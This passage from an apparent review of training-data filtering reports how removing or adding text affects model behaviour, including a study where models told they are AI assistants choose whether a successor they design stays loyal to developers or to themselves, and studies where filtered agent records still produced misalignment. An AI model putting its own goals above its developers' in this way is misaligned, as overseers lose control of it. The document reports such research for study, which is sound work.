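Such filters can also remove a lot of harmless text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), one filter caught 98% of its target documents, but only 44% of what it removed belonged to the target. If a developer used a filter like that to remove health data, most of the text it removed would not be health data.

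### How text about AI affects alignment

Pretraining text may also influence how a model behaves as an AI assistant. News articles, novels and research papers often describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to act like the AI systems described in their training text.

The researchers used the same unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model as O'Brien and colleagues for comparison and trained new versions with different amounts of text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers call the second choice misaligned because it goes against what the developers intend.

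The model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI, roughly 9% of the pretraining data, reduced this to 31%. Keeping that text and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. Adding documents about misbehaving systems instead raised it to 51%.

The invented documents described situations like those in the test, so the researchers also used questions for which they had written no documents. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 40% of the time on these questions, the filtered model 22% and the model with good examples 6%. The bad examples made no difference on these questions.

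Much of this effect remained after the models were trained as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. After assistant training, the model with added bad examples did better than the unfiltered one, a reversal like the one Li and colleagues found with 4chan. Adding good examples lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

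A model that picks the right option in a short test may act differently when it works on its own. The researchers trained only one model of each kind and used simpler assistant training than leading developers do. The good examples also did not prevent a known problem in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave more generally.

If news sites and forums opt out, a corpus will lose some text about AI, but no experiment has measured whether it loses more criticism or more praise. A developer could add good examples in either case. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last tenth of training.

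### When to remove text and when to teach with it

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing documents from the training data works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. A model can't easily work out how to modify a virus if it has never learned the facts, but it can be rude by combining ordinary words.

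That distinction explains a lot, but it is too sharp, because removing data can change a model's tendencies. Longpre and colleagues reduced abusive output by removing abusive pages, and Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices by removing text about AI. The results also depend on when researchers test the model. Removing bad examples tends to improve a model straight after pretraining, but keeping or explaining them can produce a better model after later training, especially if someone then tries to undo that training.

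Filtering training data also has limits for image models. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that filtering out unsafe images made generated images safer without noticeably reducing their quality. Models still produced some unsafe images even when their training data contained no known unsafe ones, apparently because a model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture. Further training on only safe images then made every version less safe.

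Filtering during later training can fail for less obvious reasons. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers generated records of an AI system carrying out tasks, deleted the harmful actions, and trained another model on the rest. That model still became misaligned, possibly because the remaining steps carried traces of the instructions used to generate them. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned from appropriate answers and then gave harmful or privacy-violating ones in other contexts, a problem that checking each example separately would not catch.

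Results for targeted deletion are mixed too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) deleted conversations that were predicted to cause misalignment. This often helped, but it did not consistently beat deleting the same number of conversations at random. All three studies concern small sets of examples used after pretraining, so they are only a warning about what might happen in a web corpus.

For personal data, a developer can combine removing facts with teaching behaviour. Ingrid Maas's street is a precise fact that appears on few pages, so removal should work well. Declining to help someone track down a private person is a tendency that the developer has to teach. It can do so with invented people, without keeping real addresses, much as Maini and colleagues included privacy violations among the requests that their assistant refuses.

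The same approach could work for a forum thread full of racist abuse. The developer can exclude the thread, including the names in it, and use invented or rewritten examples to teach the model to recognise such abuse. None of these studies tested whether this works as well as training on the original posts.

### How far the evidence transfers to legal exclusions

In the table, "no direct test" means that none of these experiments applied that exclusion and measured the model's behaviour.

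| Legal exclusion | Nearest experiment | Finding | How far it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites that opt out | Fan and colleagues' robots.txt filter | Slightly weaker resistance to false claims | Directly, but only for small English models; they did not test bias or safety |
| News sites that opt out | RoBERTa's further training on partisan text | Political leaning changed with the text | **No direct test.** Opt-outs change the mix much less |
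| New articles from sites that now block crawlers | Longpre and colleagues' models from different years | About 0.4 points lost per year | **No direct test.** The loss is probably smaller, since other sites still supply new text |
| Forums that opt out | Li and colleagues' 4chan models | More toxic at first, easier to correct later | **No direct test.** Most forums are far less abusive than 4chan |
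| Social networks behind a login | Further training on viral Twitter/X posts | Models skipped reasoning steps | **No direct test.** Ordinary posts may have different effects |
| Patient forums | O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter | Targeted knowledge disappeared, other abilities remained | **No direct test.** Other sites also cover health, but may lack patients' way of discussing it |
| Children's message boards | None | Unknown | **No direct test** |
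| Pages that expose groups to abuse | Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filters; Maini and colleagues' model trained only on safe pages | Less toxic output, but weaker recognition of abuse and less durable safety training | **No direct test.** The filters targeted offensive wording or harmful content, not risk to the people described |
| Opted-out pages about AI | Tice and colleagues' filter | Fewer misaligned choices | **No direct test.** Opt-outs remove only some of this text, favourable or not |
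| Names, contact details and the data of people who object | None for general behaviour | Unknown | **No direct test.** One person's data is too little text to have much effect |
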